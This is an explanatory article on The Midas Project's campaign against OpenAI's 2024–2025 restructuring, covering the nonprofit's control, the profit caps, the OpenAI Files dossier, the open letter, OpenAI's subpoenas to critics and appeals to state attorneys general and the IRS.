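# The Midas Project's campaign against OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

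## What OpenAI's nonprofit controlled and what the company wanted to change

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still oversees the business. Between 2024 and October 2025, its leaders worked to change the business's legal form so they could give investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The restructuring drew opposition from Elon Musk, a co-founder who by then ran a competitor, and from labor leaders, foundations, law professors and former employees. One of the smallest opponents was The Midas Project, a US watchdog nonprofit run by Tyler Johnston.

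In June 2025 The Midas Project and a partner group released a dossier on OpenAI. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) announced the release. The Midas Project also signed an open letter to OpenAI with Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group, and filed a complaint with the US tax authority. The restructuring ended that October, when Bret Taylor, chair of the nonprofit's board, announced a deal that put the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, above a new company, OpenAI Group PBC.

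### The Midas Project

Johnston founded the group in early 2024 to push AI companies toward stronger self-governance through public advocacy, as Johnston explained in *Announcing The Midas Project* (2024). Johnston thought regulation was the most promising remedy for AI risk but was coming too slowly, and had seen public pressure work in animal welfare. Groups such as The Humane League, where Johnston used to work, had threatened to expose food companies whose treatment of hens fell short of what customers already expected, and nearly every US food company ended up pledging to go cage-free. The method is to pick a company that lags behind its peers, ask it for something specific, and keep up the publicity until it agrees.

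The Midas Project's first target was Cognition, a startup with an autonomous coding agent and no published safety policy. When readers asked why it hadn't picked a bigger company, Johnston, the group's founder, answered that the resources needed to win probably grow with the size of the target, and that Cognition was too small to ignore a campaign. One reader replied that AI companies probably care much less about their public image than food companies do, and more about losing staff and about regulators. Johnston agreed about staff. The point about regulators later applied unusually well to OpenAI's restructuring, because two elected officials had power over it.

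The Midas Project reported in a late 2024 funding request that it had one full-time employee, Johnston, and had run since the summer on less than $25,000 and volunteer help. Its biggest institutional grant was $31,000. Johnston conceded in the request that the first campaign had a weak record (Cognition had responded with an acceptable use policy, which wasn't what the campaign asked for) and that some institutions found such adversarial work hard to fund. The group still describes most of its campaign participants as unpaid volunteers, and it says on its donation page that it doesn't accept money from the companies it monitors or their leaders.

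The public record shows very little action by The Midas Project against the restructuring in 2024. The group's funding request mentions a petition it co-led about OpenAI's slow abandonment of its safety and nonprofit mission. This may be *OpenAI: Stop Cutting Corners and Deprioritizing Safety*, a petition dated 21 May 2024 that names no organizer. Among other things, it called for a nonprofit "fully insulated" from the for-profit's financial incentives, but its complaint was about drift in general, and it came months before OpenAI published any plan to restructure. The group's earliest act aimed specifically at the plan seems to be a web form that Johnston built between late 2024 and February 2025 for people to write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Johnston did not expect them to block the deal, but hoped that scrutiny would change its value and terms. That goal is more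 modest than some of the campaign's later language suggests, and a fairer one to judge the campaign by.

### The charity and the capped-profit company

The original entity, OpenAI, Inc., is a 501(c)(3), the US tax code's category for charities, and has no shareholders. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and bar it from operating for anyone's private gain. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its early years, the charity relied on donations. OpenAI (2024) reported that these included $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and computing credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

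By 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so they added a for-profit company underneath the charity. The nonprofit's board kept the power to run the for-profit through OpenAI GP LLC, a manager company that the nonprofit wholly owned. The for-profit was at first a limited partnership called OpenAI LP and later became an LLC. Investors and employees held financial stakes in it. A holding company pooled these stakes with the nonprofit's own, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

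Contracts also reinforced the nonprofit's control. Everyone who took a stake in the company signed an agreement that its duty to its charter came first, even if they lost money as a result. The rules OpenAI (2019) announced with the new structure allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes, and barred those who did from voting on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

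OpenAI also capped investors' profits. Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round, the maximum was 100 times the investment. In TechCrunch's example, the cap on a $10 million investment takes effect only after it has returned $1 billion. If that investment generated $3 billion in total, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that later backers had different caps, and the company expected the multiples to fall as it made progress.

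OpenAI said it expected success to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. If that was right, most of the money would go to the nonprofit, and the cap on investors' returns was the nonprofit's most valuable asset. Skeptics could reasonably ask whether the cap would ever matter, because a hundredfold return is very generous. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could receive more than $10 billion before the nonprofit got any surplus from them.

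Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended this structure to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter from former employees, lawyers and others, reproduces his testimony. Altman testified that the nonprofit controlled the business, its directors owed their duty to the mission, most of them were independent, profits were capped, and AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Six months later the board fired Altman. Employees threatened to quit in large numbers, investors pressed for a reversal, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. The nonprofit had complete power on paper, but in practice that power depended on people who could leave.

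### The plans of December 2024 and May 2025

OpenAI set out its first plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. The PBC would have ordinary stock and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up control and swap its interest for shares, at a value set by independent advisers. Those shares would make it rich, and it would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

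On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. "The nonprofit will continue to control the PBC," Altman wrote in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, adding that the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Fortune (2025) reported the decision as a reversal of course, which was accurate on the question of control. But OpenAI kept its plan to move to a PBC, and Altman now said explicitly that "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" would replace the capped one.

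Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told California's attorney general that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. Those powers are real, but they differ in kind from what the nonprofit had. Under the 2019 structure it managed the business, through a company it owned, under an agreement that put the mission above profit, whereas under the new one it would choose managers who had a legal duty to balance the two. Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and colleagues (2025), in their May follow-up to *Not For Private Gain*, pointed out that a director appointed by the nonprofit would have the same duty to weigh profit as any other director, and so would that director's replacement. OpenAI could fix this by writing the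 mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, but in May it had not publicly promised to do so.

Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* noted that Taylor told reporters the same people would sit on both boards for the time being, which posed another, more practical problem. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* said a repeat of November 2023 was possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because the board had turned over almost completely and was now much closer to Altman.

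Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". Whether the caps or the new shares would give the nonprofit more money depends on how much the company eventually pays out. Let C be the most that investors and employees could collect under their caps, P the company's total payout, and s the nonprofit's fraction of the new shares. (This ignores a smaller capped stake that the nonprofit also held, and any later dilution.) Under the caps, the nonprofit gets nothing until P passes C, and then gets P − C. With shares, it gets sP. The two amounts are equal when P = C/(1 − s). With invented figures of $300 billion for C and a quarter for s, the break-even point is $400 billion. If the company pays out $200 billion, the nonprofit gets $50 billion from the shares and would have received nothing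 under the caps. If the company pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $250 billion from the shares and would have received $700 billion under the caps.

So the swap protects the nonprofit if OpenAI does only moderately well, but costs it enormously if OpenAI does what it was founded to do. Altman was in effect saying that the second case had become unlikely. Obsolete replied that the caps would then be irrelevant, and investors would have no reason to want them removed. This is a good point, but I don't think it shows that investors expect trillions, because later rounds were supposed to have lower caps than the first, and a low enough cap can limit investors' returns even if OpenAI is only an ordinary success.

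### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI had a strong case for changing something. In 2019 it had estimated that it would need $10 billion, but by May 2025 Altman was writing of hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and possibly trillions. OpenAI's letter to California pointed out that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, and that Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI. These competitors could also offer recruits and investors plain equity, while OpenAI had to explain a capped interest in an unusual partnership. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined for that reason. If OpenAI fell behind, AGI would come from companies with no charitable mission.

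Those who did invest attached conditions. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could cut its $40 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025, according to ProMarket, and an earlier round set a two-year deadline. Investors in the two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest, according to Obsolete. These terms put real pressure on OpenAI to restructure, but OpenAI had agreed to them, so its board could not treat the pressure as imposed from outside. Hedley and colleagues wanted the attorneys general to ask whether the board had formally approved the terms.

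These reasons all support ordinary shares, but they give much less support to the other half of the December plan, ending nonprofit control. OpenAI's main argument for that was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", but preventing this was close to the structure's purpose. The May reversal also suggests that the case for ending nonprofit control was weaker, since Altman told reporters that SoftBank remained committed to its full investment with the nonprofit still in control.

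OpenAI's last reason was that the change would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in history. Critics answered that the nonprofit would only be exchanging one valuable asset for another. That is true, but shares are easier to sell or borrow against than a claim on profits above a distant cap, which makes them useful to a charity that wants to make grants this decade. Whether grants for health and education serve a purpose that concerns AGI is a separate, legal question.

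### Why two attorneys general had a say

In the US, state attorneys general oversee charities. Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors neglect its purpose, and its beneficiaries (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity) are too many and too scattered to oversee it themselves. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's, Rob Bonta, had authority because the charity held its assets there.

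The attorneys general of California and Delaware enforce a stricter standard than good business judgment. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Hedley and colleagues concluded that a fair price for control would not be enough, because directors must use the charity's assets for its own purpose and not for good works in general. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reminded both offices that Delaware's attorney general may ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that misuses its powers. OpenAI denied any breach, and its lawyers chose not to argue about how far California's authority extended while the company was cooperating with both offices.

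The Markup (2025) reported that Public Citizen had been urging the two offices to investigate since the board fired Altman in 2023, and that Meta asked Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion. Both offices were already looking into OpenAI when Johnston put up the letter-writing form.

The attorneys general have authority over the nonprofit's directors but not over the directors of a PBC, whose balancing of profit and purpose only shareholders can challenge. While the nonprofit ran the business, the attorneys general could oversee the business through it, so they would lose any power that the nonprofit gave up. Jennings said in May 2025 that she would review the new plan to ensure that it "accords with OpenAI's charitable purpose" and that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control".

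## The OpenAI Files, the open letter and the subpoena

The Midas Project had no power to make OpenAI hand over anything. In June 2025 it published The OpenAI Files, a collection of information that was already public, and in August it asked OpenAI for the rest in an open letter. Fifteen days later, a process server working for OpenAI came to Johnston's door with a subpoena for The Midas Project's own documents.

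### The OpenAI Files

Johnston spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and a month turning it into a report, according to Field in *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another technology watchdog, published it as an interactive website on 18 June 2025. Field put its length at more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words. The Tech Oversight Project counted more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Most of the material had already been published, but Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that it also included confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company. These conversations became a problem once OpenAI asked for the records.

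The two groups sorted their material into four areas of concern: the restructuring, Altman's integrity as chief executive, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. On Altman, they collected remarks by former senior colleagues, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever and former chief technology officer Mira Murati, who both doubted that he should lead the company to AGI. On transparency, they quoted a Vox report on OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred departing staff for life from criticizing the company. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars.

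*The OpenAI Files* (2025) has three findings on the restructuring, and they don't all rest on the same kind of evidence:

- OpenAI planned to remove the limits on investors' returns. OpenAI had announced this itself, so there was nothing left to prove.
- OpenAI portrayed itself as preserving the nonprofit's control while "potentially disempowering" it. This was an inference from the few details OpenAI had released, and it could still have turned out wrong, because the terms weren't final.
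- Investors had pressured OpenAI into the change by making their money conditional on it. The conditions were real, and OpenAI had acknowledged them. Whether its board should have accepted them is a matter of judgment.

The groups were more careful in the findings than in the introduction, where they wrote that OpenAI was "trading its legal obligation to humanity" for unlimited returns, as if the second finding were settled. Johnston went further in the launch announcement, telling readers that the restructuring might deprive each of them of "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled".

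A compilation like this is good at showing that a company has changed its position. The best example sets two of OpenAI's own statements next to each other. In 2019 OpenAI promised to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors", and in December 2024 it described a company that would "balance" the two. Nobody has to trust an anonymous source, or The Midas Project, to see the difference. (OpenAI had withdrawn part of the December plan by June, but not this part.)

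The OpenAI Files is much weaker evidence about what went on inside the company. Many of its 200 sources cover the same few events, above all Altman's firing in November 2023, so they are not independent observations. Because it collects concerns, it also leaves out employees who had none. Some of its quotations are more direct than others. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, himself wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", whereas the remarks by Murati and Sutskever come from reporting in The Atlantic.

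Johnston did not have the documents that mattered most for the restructuring: the contract that governed the existing company and the draft terms of the new one. Field noted that the site's diagram of OpenAI's corporate structure was the authors' "best guess".

The groups arranged the reforms under responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. They asked OpenAI to keep the profit caps, keep the mission first and accept stronger oversight of its past commitments. These reforms were broader than the single, specific demand used in animal welfare campaigns, a tactic Johnston had borrowed.

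The groups also said they had received no funding, editorial direction or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply to the dossier. A month earlier, in its letter to California's attorney general, it had accused other critics of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

### The open letter of 4 August 2025

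The letter was closer to Johnston's usual method, because its signatories asked for answers to seven questions. The Midas Project, *Not For Private Gain* and EyesOnOpenAI organized it. EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labor and nonprofit organizations associated with the San Francisco Foundation. "We're trying to take OpenAI's leadership at their word," Johnston said in the announcement that Encode AI published.

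More than 100 people and organizations had signed the letter by the time it was released. The signers included four Nobel laureates, among them the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Oliver Hart, and over 50 professors. Nine had worked at OpenAI or sat on its board, including Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman. The organizers later opened the letter to the public, and by October it had more than 10,000 signatures, according to Field. The former insiders probably gave it more weight than the thousands of public signers did, since they knew what OpenAI had promised its staff.

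The signatories described themselves to OpenAI as the "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission". Al-Sibai reported in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* that they accused OpenAI of "sitting on both sides of the table" and of negotiating for humanity in private, on terms the public could not read. The signatories were correct to call themselves beneficiaries, but beneficiaries of this kind have no personal claim on the charity's assets and ordinarily can't take it to court. They therefore had good grounds for wanting answers but no legal means of getting them. Johnston's statement that each person was "entitled" to a slice of the future suggests a stronger right than the law gives.

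They first asked whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit. The existing company had that duty under its operating agreement, the contract that sets out how an LLC runs. The new company would have it only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain had argued in May. A clear yes would therefore have committed OpenAI to particular wording in a document that outsiders could check. A promise that the PBC would "pursue" the mission would have revealed very little. As a speaker on a Lawfare podcast said, nobody has ever held a PBC to account for neglecting its public benefit, and the shareholders who could do so rarely have a reason to object when the company favors them too much.

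The signatories then asked whether the nonprofit would lose power. OpenAI had already promised that the nonprofit would stay in control, so a useful answer would have listed the decisions it could still make by itself, such as whether to stop a product.

They also asked about the nonprofit directors' financial conflicts of interest. A full answer would have shown which of the people approving the deal stood to profit from it.

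Altman had largely answered the question about profit caps in May, when he announced a normal capital structure. It was still unclear whether OpenAI would lift the caps for existing investors, who had invested on the understanding that their returns were limited. The organizers complained that OpenAI had already quietly loosened this promise once, by letting the cap of 100 times an investment grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap passes 200 times within four years and 600 times within ten. An answer would have shown how much of the original promise remained and whether the money above the caps would still go to humanity's benefit.

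Two of the questions concerned what OpenAI would do as AGI came close. One asked whether it would sell AGI or leave the nonprofit to govern it. This was unsettled in August because OpenAI was reportedly renegotiating its agreement with Microsoft over rights to AGI and related technology. According to Encode AI, the existing terms left the nonprofit to decide what happened to AGI. If OpenAI had said it meant to commercialize AGI, it would have been giving up one of the protections Altman had described to the Senate in 2023.

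The other was whether OpenAI still stood by its charter, a statement of principles from 2018. In it, OpenAI makes the unusual pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. The pledge is easy to keep until another project gets close. A company with ordinary shareholders would then find it much harder to honor, because it would have to give up work that its investors had funded, so repeating the pledge in 2025 would have been informative.

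Finally, the signatories asked OpenAI to release the operating agreement, along with any estimates of the profits that might exceed the caps. This may have been the most valuable of the seven requests, because the other questions were about commitments in that agreement. With the agreement and the estimates, outsiders could have compared what the nonprofit was giving up with the shares it would get in return. From its founding, OpenAI had told the US tax authorities that any member of the public could review its governing documents. But when WIRED asked for them, OpenAI provided only a narrow financial statement and said its policy had changed in 2022, according to a summary by OODA Loop.

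OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the letter. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met privately with OpenAI's representatives months earlier to ask about the conversion, and that they did not answer its questions either.

In September OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth $100 billion, which Public Citizen treated as a reason to reject the plan outright. This was the first public price, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it was fair without the estimates the signatories had asked for. The terms of the October deal settled several of the questions. Not For Private Gain reported in its November update that the charter's pledge to stop and assist remained, but that the nonprofit had lost its governance of AGI.

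### The subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August, while Johnston was away in California, his roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal papers. OpenAI had hired a process server from an Oklahoma firm named Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for The Midas Project and one for him personally.

The subpoenas were part of Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston was not a party to the suit, but each side in a US civil case can demand evidence from outsiders, who must respond unless they get the demand narrowed or a judge throws it out. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of making a "fake takeover bid" to disrupt the company, and asked the court to stop him from further unfair action. A judge then let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company and his past plans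 for it. If Musk was secretly behind the nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, OpenAI could argue that they were part of the same campaign to disrupt the company.

OpenAI asked for much more than evidence of money from Musk. It wanted every source of The Midas Project's funding, with dates and amounts, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure and any possible changes to them. Futurism reported that Johnston later told an interviewer this covered every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had talked to, and what the former employees had said. Full compliance would have given OpenAI the confidential conversations behind the dossier and private information about people who had signed the letter.

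At least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October, by Field's count. Besides The Midas Project, they were:

- Encode AI, where a sheriff's deputy served the general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at dinnertime;
- the San Francisco Foundation;
- the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, and whose president, Max Tegmark, received one personally in August;
- Ekō, a corporate accountability group;
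- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology;
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

Some of the demands concerned lobbying. OpenAI asked Encode for its documents and communications on SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode had worked on. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

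Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's explanation after Calvin described the subpoena in public. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, Kwon wrote, and Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief against the restructuring. The other groups had opposed the restructuring too, and in theory Musk could have been backing them. Kwon added that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had only submitted comments on SB 53 and never opposed it, as The Decoder reported. (Field wrote that OpenAI had publicly fought the bill.)

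According to The Decoder, OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary said the critics kept avoiding the question of who was "really funding them", and that the public ought to know if their backers held stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars.

This suspicion had some basis. Musk had tried to buy OpenAI that February, and Meta had lobbied against the conversion. Funding a sympathetic nonprofit would have been a reasonable way for a rival to try to slow OpenAI down, and readers of *The OpenAI Files* had a legitimate interest in knowing whether one had done so.

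Calvin called the subpoenas legal intimidation in a post that *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) described as viral. Several people with less at stake also objected. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit, given how speculative the links were. He expected the demands to discourage criticism and thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

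In August the court said it was reconsidering its decision to allow this line of inquiry after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain through it. The court was commenting on OpenAI's requests in general, not ruling on The Midas Project's subpoena.

Kwon's explanation accounts for a question about money from Musk, and perhaps one about contacts with him. It does not explain why OpenAI needed every other donor's name, all of a group's communications about OpenAI's governance, or information about the group's work on a state safety bill. O'Leary's explanation does cover other donors, but it describes something OpenAI wanted the public to know, not evidence it needed against Musk. Before OpenAI made its demands, at least one group, the San Francisco Foundation, had told the company at a meeting that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

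None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Litigators often ask for more than they expect to get, and Johnston soon learned from lawyers that he did not have to produce everything. The Tech Oversight Project, which had published the dossier jointly with The Midas Project, had not reported a subpoena by October. That would be strange if OpenAI were punishing the dossier's publishers or checking the funding of everyone who opposed the restructuring. But an overbroad demand burdens whoever receives it, whatever the sender intended. Encode had three staff members and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

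Johnston said he would not have minded a question about Musk, but he objected to the rest of the request. He told Field that the Midas Project's tax filing showed it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so if Musk was paying for it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". Johnston found a lawyer and compared notes with the other groups. By late October he had so far avoided handing over the full set of documents, and there doesn't seem to have been any public ruling on the subpoena since. He also tried to buy legal insurance for the group, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

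## The appeals to the attorneys general and the tax complaint

OpenAI's critics made different and sometimes conflicting demands in their formal appeals to government, though OpenAI suspected they shared a backer. California foundations and labor groups wanted the state to move the charity's assets out of OpenAI's control. A group of lawyers and former employees wanted the charity to stay in charge of OpenAI and oversee it better. The Midas Project signed neither appeal and instead went to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can revoke a charity's tax exemption but had no say over the restructuring.

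### Who asked for what

In January, the California groups warned Bonta in the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the December plan would endanger assets OpenAI held in trust for charity. On 9 April, about 60 petitioners followed up with a formal petition, which obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

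The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI and then sue it. The signers wanted a court to halt the restructuring, value the nonprofit's assets in full and transfer them to charities with no ties to OpenAI. The valuation had to include the right to control the business and come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk had bid. Their model was California's approach in the 1990s, when the state made nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies fund independent foundations. Two of the signers, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, were created through such conversions.

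*Not For Private Gain* was sent to both attorneys general on 17 April. Ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates signed it. They asked the two offices to stop the restructuring in its planned form, get answers to 13 questions and preserve six safeguards in the existing structure. They also wanted a stronger nonprofit board, with its own staff and budget and a majority of directors who had no financial interest in the business, and the removal of any director who had undermined the board's decision on the restructuring.

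The Midas Project's name is not on the petition, the April letter or the May follow-up, which had five signers. Its partner on the dossier, the Tech Oversight Project, signed the April letter, and Tech Oversight California signed the petition. The Midas Project doesn't seem to have published a letter to either attorney general. Its known contribution to these appeals is Johnston's letter-writing form. It joined both groups only for the August open letter, and most of the questions in that letter closely follow the six safeguards.

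### The case for keeping control

Hedley and colleagues began *Not for Private Gain* with the wording of OpenAI's charitable purpose, under which building AGI is only a means. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said the same in 2019: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

On this reading, to justify the restructuring, OpenAI has to show both that it would compete better and that humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI before its rivals do. Hedley and colleagues doubted the second, citing reports of hurried safety testing and a broken promise to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to the team responsible for AGI's safety. They argued that OpenAI's duty to put humanity first was what most distinguished it from its rivals, and that the plan would remove that duty. If the worry was that a Chinese company would reach AGI first, OpenAI could lend its staff and computing power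 to another American company.

They were right about the wording, but the wording doesn't settle how much control a charity should trade for money. OpenAI's charter also says the organization must be at the cutting edge of AI to have any effect on how AGI turns out, and a nonprofit with complete control of a company that had fallen far behind would control very little of importance. The useful question, which Hedley and colleagues wanted the attorneys general to ask, was what alternatives the board had analyzed before it decided to give up control.

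Hedley and colleagues also rejected the idea that OpenAI could pay for control. Taylor had pledged in November 2024 that the nonprofit would get full value for its stake (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems*). They replied that no sum would be enough, because nobody was selling comparable influence over AGI and the nonprofit could not buy it back. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They also noted that the December plan put no price on control, since the shares would compensate the nonprofit only for its financial interest.

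This argument depends on control being worth something in practice, and the two groups of critics disagree about whether it is. The California petitioners thought the board had already lost control to people with a financial stake in the company when Altman returned in November 2023. Public Citizen had similarly told Bonta in an earlier letter that the for-profit had won. If the board can't use its powers, it makes sense to give the assets to people who can, but a transfer for $97.4 billion would be a terrible mistake if control is irreplaceable. Hedley and colleagues partly conceded that control on paper was not enough by asking for a better-staffed and more independent board.

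### The six safeguards

Hedley and colleagues took most of their six safeguards from Altman's Senate testimony and the last one from the charter. They updated their assessment in May, after OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

| Safeguard | Structure at the time | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
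| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Rumored no | No |
| Majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-minded project close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

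"By default" refers to what Delaware law provides if a company adds no special terms. OpenAI had published so few details that Hedley and colleagues could assess only the default. The May reversal therefore improved two entries slightly, from "no" to "no by default", and made the entry on profit caps worse.

The improvement was small because the nonprofit would still go from manager to voting shareholder. Delaware's Supreme Court noted in *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005) that majority voting power alone does not put a shareholder in "active control".

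In their May follow-up to *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley and colleagues wanted OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation and make that priority enforceable. OpenAI could either give the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the old operating agreement, including the power to fire both executives and directors, or set up another enforcement system as independent as the attorneys general. They called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" and saw it as a sign that the board was listening.

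### OpenAI's reply to California

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the California petition on 15 May. They answered the petitioners' arguments better than those of Hedley and colleagues, to whom they were not writing.

The lawyers called it "just not true" that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control, but their denial had become correct only ten days earlier. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* pointed out that the petitioners had accurately described OpenAI's public plan in April. The lawyers had a stronger argument against the comparison with the health conversions of the 1990s, because the actions against those providers relied on a California statute that covers health facilities and has no counterpart for AI companies. The conversions still show what a state can achieve when it bargains hard, but Bonta could not use the same statute against OpenAI.

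The lawyers accepted for the sake of argument that all of the nonprofit's assets were held in charitable trust. They wrote that those assets were mainly its financial interests in the for-profit, and that nobody had diverted them. The nonprofit had transferred some assets to the new company in 2019, but it got a capped stake in return, at a fair value based on an independent valuation. This is a reasonable defense of the 2019 deal, and the cases the petitioners cited involved cruder conduct, such as fraudulent telemarketing for charities. The argument is weak for the 2025 deal, in which the nonprofit would trade its claim on profits above the caps for shares, because whether that diverts charitable assets depends on how many shares it gets, and the lawyers gave no number. They also didn't list the right to run the business as an asset, although both groups of critics cared about it most.

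The lawyers dismissed the petitioners' remedies on similar grounds. They argued that there was no conversion to stop and no change of control to value, and that Musk's bid was a sham. They had a point about the bid, because a hostile offer from a rival is a poor guide to what a charity's assets are worth. But OpenAI needed a valuation even if control did not change, because it was replacing one financial interest with another.

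The reply made two useful commitments on the six safeguards. The nonprofit would be able to remove the PBC's directors, as Hedley and colleagues wanted, and its own board would remain majority independent. The lawyers did not say whether the PBC's board would be majority independent too. Tyler Whitmer, an organizer of *Not For Private Gain*, welcomed the power to remove directors but told Obsolete that it was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit already had. The lawyers did not say that the mission would outrank profit, and they made no promise about who would own AGI or about assisting another project. They wrote that the nonprofit would "enjoy access" to the PBC's technology, which suggested to Obsolete something closer to a license than ownership.

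The lawyers also defended the employees who had backed Altman in 2023, calling it an "outrageous claim" that they had acted for money. But one of those employees told Obsolete that staff were in the middle of a share sale and "people had millions of dollars on the line". Although this account comes from only one anonymous person, it supports the petitioners' view that financial interests had defeated the board.

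The reply named Musk nearly twenty times, by Obsolete's count, and presented the critics' arguments as repeating those of OpenAI's competitors. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, complained that OpenAI was meanwhile emailing the coalition's members to offer partnerships. *Not For Private Gain* told Obsolete that it was independent of the other critics and had received no money from any OpenAI competitor.

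### The tax rules

The California petitioners had also accused OpenAI of violating its tax exemption. OpenAI's lawyers denied this and added in a footnote that when Bonta's office turned down a request from Musk in April, it had said that such matters were for the IRS to decide. In July The Midas Project filed a tax complaint against OpenAI with the IRS.

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts an organization from income tax if it is organized and operated exclusively for charitable purposes. It can have minor purposes of other kinds, but the Supreme Court held in *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945) that a single substantial non-charitable purpose destroys the exemption.

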